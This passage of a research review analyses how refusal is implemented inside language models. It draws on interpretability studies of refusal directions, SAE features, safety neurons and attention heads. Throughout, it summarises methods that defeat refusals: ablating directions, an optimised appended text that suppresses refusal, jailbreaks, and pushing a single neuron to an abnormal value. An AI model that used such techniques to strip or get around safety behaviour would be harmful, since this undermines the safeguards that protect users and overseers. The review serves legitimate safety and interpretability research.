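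Refusal directions lie in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. A direction they trained there reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it, and still reduced it by 127.5% after the same correction. The objection is therefore weaker for refusal than for the toy network.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the proposed check would also label unit 3 of the toy network, which carries the signal, an illusion, because the corrected version of that direction keeps only 20% of its effect. They also point out that the direction in the MLP block changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their view, such pathways reflect how networks spread information over many units. Geiger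 also co-authored the conference version of the original paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for Subspace Activation Patching*.

When counting backups, whether the model uses a direction without intervention matters more than the direction's label. A pathway that is inactive during ordinary refusals may really exist in the network, but it does not contribute to those refusals.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, raise a related concern that does apply to the residual stream. They prove that when an activation is split into parts at right angles, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect selects such parts. In 14 models, directions trained this way on activations just before the output had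 far larger effects than the whole activation. The excess mostly disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training target, to match the network's own effect.

Wollschläger and colleagues' search also keeps rewarding stronger effects. Suppose four directions are at right angles to each other, and removing any one of them cancels 80% of a refusal score. Their effects total 320%, so the other dimensions would have to contribute −220% to bring the sum to 100%. The four directions would then not be separate shares of the refusal. This is an inference, because Tanyel and Ayvaz studied copied activations on tasks such as judging a film review, and the effects add up exactly only for small changes.

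A model's behaviour alone cannot show which direction it uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if one direction works, so do infinitely many others, because adding any multiple of a component that does not affect the output gives another working direction. They also compared directions from two extraction methods for traits such as politeness and formality. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the directions had similar effects on the traits. However, two directions that hardly steer the model would also have similar effects, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the algebra.

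Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that, when appended to harmful requests, would weaken the first independent direction in the model's activations. With the text they found, the model answered 36% of the requests, about as many as when they removed the direction itself. Input text can therefore affect this direction, unlike unit 2 of the toy network, which no input can change. But the researchers also selected the text for making the model comply, so it may have worked partly in other ways. The result also doesn't show that the direction plays a part in ordinary refusals.

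### Later searches

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, derived several directions from different regions of the activations that harmful requests produce. In all eight models they tested, removing several of these directions together stopped more refusals than removing one, which supports the view that a single direction misses part of refusal. But many of the directions were moderately or strongly aligned with one another and with the mean-difference direction. They therefore dispute the requirement that a cone's directions be at right angles to one another, which they think may discard meaningful directions.

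Closely aligned directions could also be imperfect estimates of one signal. Removing a direction whose cosine with the signal is 0.9 leaves 19% of the signal, and removing a second, slightly different estimate can eliminate much of the rest. Removing several directions also made the activations for different harmful requests more alike and moved them closer to those for harmless ones, so the intervention may have erased some of the model's information about the requests along with the signal to refuse.

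In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) tested newer models, mainly the Qwen 3 family of reasoning models from 2025. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered after Winninger removed the leading directions found by a new search method.

| Model | None removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
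| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing the leading direction from the 8B model left most refusals intact, but removing more directions eliminated many of those. This is better evidence of redundancy than a cone is, because what remained after the first removal was enough to sustain the refusals. General damage to the model doesn't explain the later loss of refusals, since removing up to ten random directions didn't change refusal rates in the 8B and 14B models. In the 1.7B model, however, removing random directions was enough to raise the share of requests answered from 22% to 45%.

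A poor estimate of the leading direction is also an unlikely explanation. Winninger ran Wollschläger and colleagues' cone search on the 8B model too, and that search directly rewards directions that stop refusals. Removing the best single direction it found got the model to answer only 23% of the requests. Removing five of its directions raised the figure only to 34%, so the cone search offers little support for extra dimensions here.

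The later directions also don't look like full refusal signals. Removing them while leaving the leading one in place was much less effective. When Winninger added each direction to harmless requests in the 8B model, the leading one caused refusals. The second caused some refusals but soon made the output incoherent, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth caused no refusals. The remaining directions may be enough only in combination. Winninger also says an implementation mistake could explain the mismatch between the removal and addition results.

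The 14B model still refused about four-fifths of the requests after five directions were removed. It may have further refusal signals, or the search may have missed the important ones. Its score on a general knowledge test also dropped, and Winninger could not explain why. Winninger considers measurement the study's main weakness, because another model judged the answers and the judge's scores can shift with the wording of its instructions.

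## Comparing the directions behind different kinds of refusal

The researchers in the previous section searched for extra directions behind refusals of harmful requests. Chat models also decline requests because they lack an ability, need more information or don't know the answer. A single fault can disable all these kinds of refusal if they pass through one control near the output, but if each kind has its own control, a fault in one should leave the others working.

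### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad and colleagues compared 11 sets of prompts in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Six sets concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests for things the model can't do or prompts that treat it as a person with a body. Two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last comes from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. For each set, the researchers computed a mean-difference direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

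The reported cosine similarities between the resulting directions for Gemma were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but they ranged from 0.92 between hate speech and crime to −0.06 between incomplete requests and XSTest. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for incapacity and missing information.

The XSTest direction belongs in the safety group, despite its "over-refusal" label, because Joad and colleagues built it by comparing XSTest's unsafe prompts with its harmless ones. In a separate analysis, they compared harmless prompts that the model refused with ones it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual harmful-minus-harmless direction. Mistaken refusals may therefore involve a different signal, though this direction varied more from sample to sample.

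### Adding the directions

Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Without steering, the model refused half of each set. With strong steering, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers added. Most directions had similar effects in Llama and Qwen. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect in Qwen.

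Weaker steering is more informative, because all directions that work look the same once the model refuses nearly everything. At about a third of the strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse 91 to 99% of the harmful prompts, but over-refusal was 38 to 40% with the four directions for incapacity and missing information, and 56 to 82% with the other seven. The paper doesn't explain why some of these over-refusal rates are below the 50% that the test set should give without steering, so the comparison between directions is more reliable than the rates themselves.

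A shared control could produce this pattern. Suppose each direction combines a shared component with a specific one, and all these components are at right angles to one another. If two directions contain equal amounts of the shared component and have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of √0.5, or about 0.71, with that component. Adding 10 units of either direction then adds about 7.1 units along the shared component. A direction with less of the shared component would also cause refusals, but only at a higher strength.

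The wording of the refusals differed more clearly between directions. When Gemma was steered along the direction for unsupported requests and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it objected that it had no body. A separate model then classified 25 refusals per direction by the reason they gave. With the direction for prompts that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its own limitations. The same direction most often produced safety refusals in Llama and Qwen, so the effect on wording is less consistent than the Gemma examples suggest.

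The topics of the prompts could also explain differences in wording, so Joad and colleagues rewrote Gemma's prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the resulting direction raised the number of refusals citing incapacity from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewritings changed the count by between −3 and +7. Wording can therefore change while the topic stays fixed, but the effect was large in only one of the six tests.

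### Removing the directions

The directions' effects differ much more when they are removed than when they are added. Joad and colleagues removed each direction and tested the effect on prompts from all 11 sets. The table shows the percentage of refusals that disappeared.

| Source of the removed direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
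| Safety (CoCoNot) | 59.5 | 32.0 | 0.4 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Professional advice | 8.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| XSTest | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Treating the model as a person | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Unsupported requests | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Indeterminate requests | 2.6 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
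| Mixed prompts, as given in the main text | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Mixed prompts, average of five samples in the appendix | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |

Joad and colleagues say that the direction behind the 87.1, 69.5 and 81.1% figures came from a mixture of prompts from all 11 sets, and they take its success as evidence of a shared core. Their appendix contradicts this description. The Qwen figure matches the result for a direction from WildGuardMix alone, a set of prompts about safety. The Llama and Gemma figures match the best result from five samples of short questions that the model refuses outright. The directions in the last row, which do draw evenly on all 11 sets, removed fewer than half of the refusals on average.

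After this correction, the Qwen results are still evidence for a shared control. The direction from WildGuardMix safety prompts removed 92.4% of refusals in the safety group and 75.7% of the others. A direction learned only from harmful requests could not remove so many of the others if refusals for incapacity and missing information had fully separate controls. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 95.7% and 25.0%, so most of the other refusals must have had some support outside that direction. The Llama figures are harder to interpret because the test prompts were ones a Qwen model had refused, and Llama may have answered some of them even without the intervention.

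Joad and colleagues also write that removing "the safety-derived direction" makes safety refusals collapse while leaving many other refusals in place. An appendix table supports the claim about safety refusals for most sets. After the removal, the three models still refused 0 to 15% of the prompts from WildGuardMix and SorryBench, the source of the hate speech, crime, inappropriate-topic and advice sets. But Llama still refused 43% of the safety prompts from CoCoNot. The models refused 11 to 49% of the prompts in the four sets about incapacity and missing information.

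It is unclear which direction produced these results. The general safety direction in the table above removed only 2.5 to 8.4% of refusals in the safety group, so it can't be responsible unless the tests differed in some other way. The more successful WildGuardMix direction fits the collapse better, but it removed only a quarter of Gemma's non-safety refusals, whereas the appendix table implies a loss of more than half. Joad and colleagues also report that over-refusal dropped towards zero, but they had chosen harmless prompts that Gemma already answered, so Gemma's over-refusal rate started at zero.

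### Whether 32 prompts are enough

Random variation between small samples could make two directions look different even if the model used a single one. Joad and colleagues checked this by repeatedly sampling 32 prompts from the same category. In Gemma, directions from the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. The hate speech set contains only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 from it share at least 14. Even with this overlap, variation this small can't explain cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between categories.

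The choice of sampled prompts matters more when removing refusals. In Qwen, five samples of 33 mixed prompts gave directions that removed between 16.8% and 63.8% of refusals. The researchers also repeated the steering experiment in Gemma with up to 128 prompts per category, and the refusal rates changed by at most four percentage points. But the steering was strong enough that the model refused nearly everything, so this test would miss most differences.

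A larger sample wouldn't correct for differences in how researchers choose prompts. Two directions, each computed from 32 WildGuardMix prompts, removed 12.5% and 87.1% of Qwen's refusals. The more successful one used curated harmful and harmless prompts, so either set could explain the difference. The mixed directions used the same curated harmless prompts, but the single-category directions did not. The single-category directions' poor performance may therefore reflect how the prompts were chosen as well as the kind of refusal.

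In the shared-component example, if two categories' directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing one direction leaves half of the shared component in the other category's activations, which could be enough to sustain a refusal. With a cosine of 0.92, as between hate speech and crime in Gemma, only 8% would remain. Yet removing the hate speech direction ended just 0.6% of Gemma's refusals in the whole safety group. Differences between the categories can't easily explain such a small effect, so the table is poor evidence that each kind of refusal is controlled separately.

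### A shared core with a specific tail

Joad and colleagues explain their results with a core of SAE features shared by many kinds of refusal and a tail of features specific to a few. For each set, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered, then averaged the vectors of the top ten. Adding this average raised refusal and over-refusal together, as the original directions had, while random features had much weaker effects. The tail includes features associated with legal disclaimers and with terse replies such as "I don't understand".

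On this account, different directions cause refusals because each contains part of the core, and the tail shapes the wording. The steering results support the claim that core features are enough to cause refusal, but they don't show that every refusal needs those features.

The size of the core is also uncertain. Joad and colleagues listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each set and report that 878 to 893 were common to all 11 lists, depending on the layer. Their pairwise counts rule this out, because any feature common to all 11 lists must also be common to every pair, and the least similar pairs share only 787, 767 and 731 features in the three layers.

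Those overlaps are far above the 61 features that two random lists would share. But most SAE features are inactive at any given token, so fewer than 1,000 may distinguish refused prompts from answered ones at a single token. Tied features would then fill the rest of each list, and breaking the ties in the same order would put the same features in every list. The ten-feature steering experiment avoids this problem.

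*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a sequence in which specific features come before common ones. It treats the specific features as representations of particular harms, and the common ones, which relate to things like compliance and approval, as the refusal mechanism. Suppressing the common features blocks refusal and reduces the influence of the earlier harm features. This resembles Case C. Joad and colleagues took their features from the token just before the reply, so their core may consist mainly of signals from the later stage.

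### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao and colleagues studied these two stages in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They took the harmfulness direction from the token where activations cluster by harm, and the refusal direction from the token where they cluster by refusal. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Some of that difference could come from using different tokens, so the causal tests are more informative.

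Adding either direction to a harmless request can make the models refuse. This would happen if the harmfulness direction acted on an earlier stage that then triggers refusal. Zhao and colleagues' test with the question about harm, described earlier, separates the directions because a model that recognizes harm must answer "Certainly". But the correct answer for harmless requests is already "No", so a direction that only promotes refusal words would leave the answer unchanged.

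Harmful requests provide a better test, because the model normally answers "Certainly" when asked whether they could cause harm. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", as expected if the model no longer recognized the harm. Adding the refusal direction also changed it to "No", the opposite of what adding a harm signal should do. This suggests that the refusal direction partly encodes a tendency to produce negative words.

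Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. This supports the view that several harmfulness signals feed into one largely shared mechanism for refusal.

The two stages can also fail separately. Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) weaken the refusal signal without reversing the internal judgment of harm. Training models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on that judgment. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a similar failure in some languages with less training data, where harm remains detectable in the activations but doesn't trigger a refusal.

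A model may still represent a request as harmful when it fails to refuse, but that signal serves as a backup only if something acts on it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to those of harmful or harmless instructions. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. A system that used Latent Guard to block replies would have a second way to decline harmful requests, although both ways would depend on the same internal recognition of harm.

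*HARC* (2026) trains the harmfulness and refusal directions to move together. Closer coupling should make recognized harm more likely to trigger a refusal. It might also make the two signals fail together more often.

Work from 2026 extends the separation to other models. Joad and colleagues note that Zhang and Sun also split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. But the four models in that comparison differed in what refusal depended on. Refusal appeared to depend on harm in OLMo and GPT-OSS, and on broader moral content in a third model. The results for the fourth were inconclusive, and only the OLMo finding about harm had causal evidence. Finding one control for refusal near the output therefore doesn't tell us which signals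 influence it.

The evidence for separate controls within safety refusal is weaker. The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* reports two almost orthogonal directions that control refusal for two categories of harm. The post describes using SAE features and ablation to check that each could be steered separately, but it leaves out details for a forthcoming paper. This makes it hard to tell whether each direction affected only its own category or both eventually acted through the same control.

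### Safety refusals and "I don't know"

A model that doesn't know an answer may decline in words that resemble a safety refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares these two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number and one for a real private individual's, each paired with a similar request that the model can properly answer. The study used three chat models and versions of them with further training in both kinds of refusal.

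At the layer where they were most similar, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79. The study also reports projections of 0.92 to 0.95 from each direction onto their common direction, but these follow from the cosines and aren't further evidence. The common direction lies halfway between the two, so a cosine of c gives a projection of √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even for directions at right angles.

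In Gemma-2-9B, the matched prompts still gave a much higher cosine similarity (0.71) than the 0.30 Joad and colleagues found between general safety and unsupported requests. The comparison isn't exact, because the studies used different layers and a request for an unknown fact differs from one for an unsupported task. But it suggests that part of the apparent distance between kinds of refusal comes from differences between the prompts. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) controls for this with pairs of prompts that differ only in the part that causes the model to abstain, using separate pairs for ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety.

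Safety and knowledge refusals overlap unevenly in the model's activations. The matched-prompt study trained simple classifiers on activations to distinguish requests that call for a refusal from matched requests that can be answered. Classifiers trained on safety prompts were 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge prompts, but those trained on knowledge prompts were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety prompts (chance is 50%). The study interprets this as a process in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason in later layers. The classifiers alone can't establish that sequence, because information can be present in activations without affecting the reply.

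Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, extracted an abstention direction from harmless questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics or false premises. Its cosine similarity with the safety-refusal direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. When they added the abstention direction, responses mostly cited missing information or rejected the question's premise, whereas adding the safety-refusal direction produced responses that almost always cited safety.

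Steering a model away from abstention can also stop it from refusing harmful requests, even though the two kinds of refusal are worded differently. When Lim and colleagues did this, the models answered 72 to 100% of 100 harmful prompts, nearly all of which they would otherwise have refused. Steering with a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Removing the abstention direction's overlap with the safety-refusal direction weakened the effect substantially in Qwen and Gemma, but in Llama the share of prompts answered only fell from 88% to 87%.

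The Llama result could occur even if the two behaviours share no signal at the layer where the researchers intervened. Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers, so both signals could feed a general tendency to withhold an answer. Lim and colleagues leave this possibility open, since adding the abstention direction also made models withhold answers in ordinary open-ended conversation.

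Steering away from abstention is also a stronger intervention than removing the abstention direction, because it can offset other signals that would have sustained the refusal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that abstention and safety refusal interact before the output, but it doesn't show that an ordinary safety refusal would fail without the abstention signal.

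## Switching off features, neurons and attention heads

A direction in the residual stream can carry the combined output of many components, so counting directions doesn't tell us how many components a refusal depends on. Researchers have tried to count these components by switching off SAE features, MLP neurons and attention heads. Their counts range from one to several thousand, largely because the studies count different units and remove them in different ways.

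### Counting critical features

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for the SAE features that refusal depends on in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they sought a small set of features whose removal turns the refusal into an answer. They started with features whose vectors resemble the refusal direction and discarded those that seemed to make little difference. The table gives the results, with the second row calculated from the reported success rates of 33% and 70%.

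| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered with nothing removed | 4 | 71 |
| Prompts answered without the critical features | about 284 | about 603 |
| Critical features, all prompts combined | 2,538 | 110 |
| Critical features that were inactive on the prompts | 1,656 | 77 |
| Prompts answered when only the active ones were removed | 103 | 372 |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma, so the critical features matter more to refusal than random active ones. But the random features did not have to resemble the refusal direction, so the control doesn't show that the critical features matter more than other features that resemble it.

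The gap between 2,538 critical features in Gemma and 110 in Llama probably reflects the limits of the search rather than a difference between the models. In Llama, Prakash and colleagues considered only ten features per layer, because the replies quickly became degenerate. They skipped the first two layers and took the refusal direction from layer 13, which leaves 11 layers and 110 candidates, the same number they report as critical. In Gemma, they allowed up to 200 features per layer, which by the same calculation gives 2,800 candidates, and they reported about nine-tenths of these as critical. A wider search might have found more features in either model.

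The totals also combine the feature sets for all the prompts, so a single refusal may depend on far fewer features. And they can count the same refusal signal repeatedly, because the residual stream carries it from layer to layer and each layer's own SAE can represent it as a new feature.

Most of the features' labels don't describe harm detectors either. Of the 110 features in Llama, 17 had descriptions related to harm, sex or morality, 26 concerned punctuation or programming, and 59 were "miscellaneous". An automated system wrote the descriptions. When human annotators assigned features to categories of harm, the annotators' labels agreed with the features' activity only 13% of the time.

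### Critical features that were inactive

In both models, most of the features identified as critical for a prompt were inactive on that prompt. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing by itself. Yet when Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the number of prompts answered fell by about 38% in Llama and 64% in Gemma. They conclude that removing the active features must activate some of the inactive ones, which then sustain the refusal. They call this a hydra effect, a term from earlier work on how networks compensate for damage.

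If they are right, these models have standby backups, which would be stronger evidence of redundancy than anything in the direction studies. But some features may simply be inactive on the prompt and become active when the model writes its refusal, without compensating for anything.

Prakash and colleagues therefore removed the active features and recorded where the inactive ones became active. In Llama, 74% became active on the fixed tokens that surround the user's text. About 97% of those, or roughly 72% of the features in this test, became active on the first token, a marker that opens every text.

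This is a serious problem for the backup reading. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's activations are the same whether the user goes on to ask about explosives or baking. A feature that becomes active there can't be a response to anything harmful in the request.

Removing features can also disturb the first token, which can affect the reply because later tokens read from it. But the first token holds the same values for every request, so the effect is more like a change in the refusal threshold than a second detector of harm. Suppose a model refuses at a score of 3, and removing some features lowers a harmful request's score from 4 to 2.5. If disturbing the first token adds 1 to every score, the harmful request ends up at 3.5 and the model still refuses, even though nothing else has taken over recognizing harm. Checking whether borderline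 harmless requests also move towards refusal could help distinguish a threshold change from a second detector.

The first-token activity may also be a sign of general damage. Removing a feature can change activity at the first token only if the feature was active there, so some of the removed features must have been part of a state that all prompts share. Llama also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its average loss on the Pile, a large, varied text collection, rose from 2.46 to 3.35, so the probability it gave the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.4 on average. Removing the refusal direction left the loss at 2.46. Prakash and colleagues describe the loss after feature removal as slightly higher, which fits Gemma (3.40 to 3.55) better than Llama.

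The backup reading is more plausible in Gemma. The previously inactive features became active on a range of tokens, and the first token accounted for only 16% of the activity. Prakash and colleagues also forced these features on at the first token while Gemma processed harmless requests. At a low setting, Gemma warned that meditation is "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at higher settings it refused to discuss it. Llama produced garbled text that repeated "no". Gemma's features can evidently push the model towards refusing, but forcing them on doesn't show that they do so when other features are missing.

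A further experiment suggests that many of the features in Llama work in sequence rather than as backups for each other. Prakash and colleagues used a statistical model of how features interact to find a second set related to the first. When they removed only the second set, Llama gave harmful answers to 330 of 372 prompts. If the two sets were backups for each other, the first should have kept the refusals in place. Removing the second set also switched off 12% of the active features in the first set, on average, and weakened the rest by 81%.

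In Gemma, by contrast, removing the first set switched the second off completely, so the second set depended on the first and couldn't have replaced it. Removing only the second set led to harmful answers on eight prompts, about 3% of those tested.

### How the dictionary changes the count

An SAE can make one signal look like several. Suppose a single signal adds 4 to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the score reaches 1.5. If the SAE reconstructs that signal from two features that each add 2, removing either one leaves a score of 2, so the model still refuses. The features look like backups for each other even though the model has only one signal. This splitting is common in large SAEs, which may replace a general feature for crime with narrower ones for fraud and theft.

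In a small dictionary, by contrast, one feature can cover two separate detectors. Removing it disables both, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had no backup.

Removing features can also leave some of the refusal signal behind. Researchers usually add back the part of each activation that the SAE misses, as Prakash and colleagues did, so that the model keeps working, but that part may contain some of the signal. In the example above, if the SAE captures only 2.4 of the signal's 4 units, removing every relevant feature leaves 1.6, and the model still refuses. In Prakash and colleagues' experiment, about two-thirds of refusals survived in Gemma and three in ten in Llama, and the leftover signal could explain some of these.

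The features an SAE finds depend partly on chance. Prakash and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A second SAE for the same model could therefore produce a largely different list of critical features. The training text also matters, as seen earlier with the two dictionaries for a small Qwen model. A claim about redundancy based on SAE features would be much stronger if it held up across several dictionaries, and Prakash and colleagues call for such replication.

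### Removing groups of neurons

Neurons avoid these problems because they are parts of the model itself. Researchers long preferred SAE features anyway, arguing that neurons mix unrelated concepts and are hard to interpret. In 2026, Arora and colleagues weakened the case for SAE features by showing that a description of a model's computations using MLP neurons is about as sparse as one using SAE features.

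Two studies from 2024 shaped later work on refusal. Wei and colleagues reported that removing about 3% of the weights in Llama-2 chat models severely weakened their refusals with little effect on other abilities. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Jianhui Chen and colleagues identified about 5% of neurons as safety neurons. To test whether these neurons were sufficient for safe behavior, they copied the neurons' activity from a safety-trained model into a version without that training, which restored over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance on safety tests.

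Later estimates are smaller. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that removing 0.2 to 3% of neurons can almost eliminate safety behavior. It defines safety neurons as those that are important on malicious prompts but not on benign ones.

*No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families. The table shows how many of 313 harmful questions each model answered before and after the most extensive removal of safety neurons. Another model judged the answers, and human experts reviewed its judgments.

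| Model | Intact | Safety neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 252 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 279 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 270 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 210 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 176 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 0 | 221 |

A model's refusal rate when intact poorly predicts how well its refusals survive damage. Qwen2.5-14B refused more reliably than Qwen2.5-1.5B before the removal but answered more questions after it. Llama-3.2-3B retained its refusals best, still declining 137 of the 313 questions.

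Xie and colleagues describe the original models as having a single point of failure with limited redundancy. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) likewise say the weakness arises because safety information is concentrated in a small subset of neurons. Both groups train models to spread refusal more widely, which a later section covers.

The removal experiments show concentration but don't rule out redundancy. In all three simple models introduced earlier, removing all three features ends the refusal, even in Case A, where any one feature is enough to produce it. Similarly, removing a whole group of safety neurons could end refusals even if the group contained many backups.

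In a model with 500,000 MLP neurons, 0.2 to 3% is still 1,000 to 15,000 neurons, so the group could contain many duplicates. A researcher could test this by removing the neurons a few at a time. Refusals would begin to fail almost at once if they depended on every neuron, but only after most of the group was gone if there were many backups.

### One neuron, one head

The lowest count comes from *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026). Kazemi, Chegini and Safi intervened on one neuron in each of seven models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and ended most refusals. They take this as a sign that safety is not robustly distributed across a model's weights.

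However, the single-neuron result came from pushing the neuron's activity to an abnormal value, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off. In Case A, the model still refuses after losing one of its three features, but forcing that feature to −8 drops the score to 0 even though the other two still add 4 each. The result therefore shows that changing one neuron can override refusal, but not that refusal depends on that neuron.

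The result is also less surprising because an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Changing one neuron's activity therefore steers the model along a direction, and earlier studies had already shown that one direction can suppress refusal. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, so this kind of influence isn't unique to refusal.

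Results on attention heads are mixed. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou et al., 2024) reported that removing a single head from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which changed only 0.006% of the parameters, made the model answer 16 times as many harmful queries. Yet in Arditi's earlier work on Llama-2 7B, the model still refused strongly after a set of heads that could induce refusal was removed. The choice of heads and what replaces their output seem to matter more than how many are removed.

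### From particular harms to refusal in Claude

Most of these experiments used small open models, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced refusals in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with learned features that were easier to interpret, then mapped which features influenced the first word of its reply to a given prompt.

They found that features for specific kinds of harmful content feed into more general "harmful request" features, which promote refusal. The specific features are active mainly on ordinary text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones are active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant. This suggests that fine-tuning created the general features by connecting concepts the model already had.

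One prompt spelled out the word "bomb" in separate letters, then told Claude to put them together and explain how to make a bomb. Claude refused. According to the trace, it first assembled the word, which activated features for bombs and weapons. These activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which made the reply more likely to start with "I".

This arrangement looks like Case C, with many detectors feeding a shared signal. It also resembles the pattern in Gemma-2-2B, where adding any of several specific harm features could trigger a refusal. If one detector failed, a request that is harmful in several ways could still activate the shared features through the others. But if the shared features failed, the detectors would have no obvious way to cause a refusal.

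The trace doesn't establish that the shared features are a strict bottleneck. The same researchers found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined, and in one jailbreak they found competing circuits for refusing and complying. Each map covers a single prompt, and the published examples are ones where the method worked. The method also learns its features, so the cluster of harmful-request features could be one signal that it has split into several.

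### One main job per neuron

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata considered each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, because the two can have different roles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how you treat weak activity and what you count as one job.

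Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the same contribution for two unrelated subjects, promoting the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

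These findings make it more reasonable to count neurons, because removing one is less likely to disrupt several unrelated functions. But redundancy depends on how many neurons perform the same function, which these findings don't measure. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Factual recall therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, even though each one is readable. The same could be true of refusal, but they didn't test it in this experiment.

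Most neuron activity also matters little at any given moment. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss on ordinary text by only 2.9%. A random neuron is therefore probably dispensable, so showing that safety neurons matter more than random ones is not a demanding test.

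The share removed is smaller when measured across the whole model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

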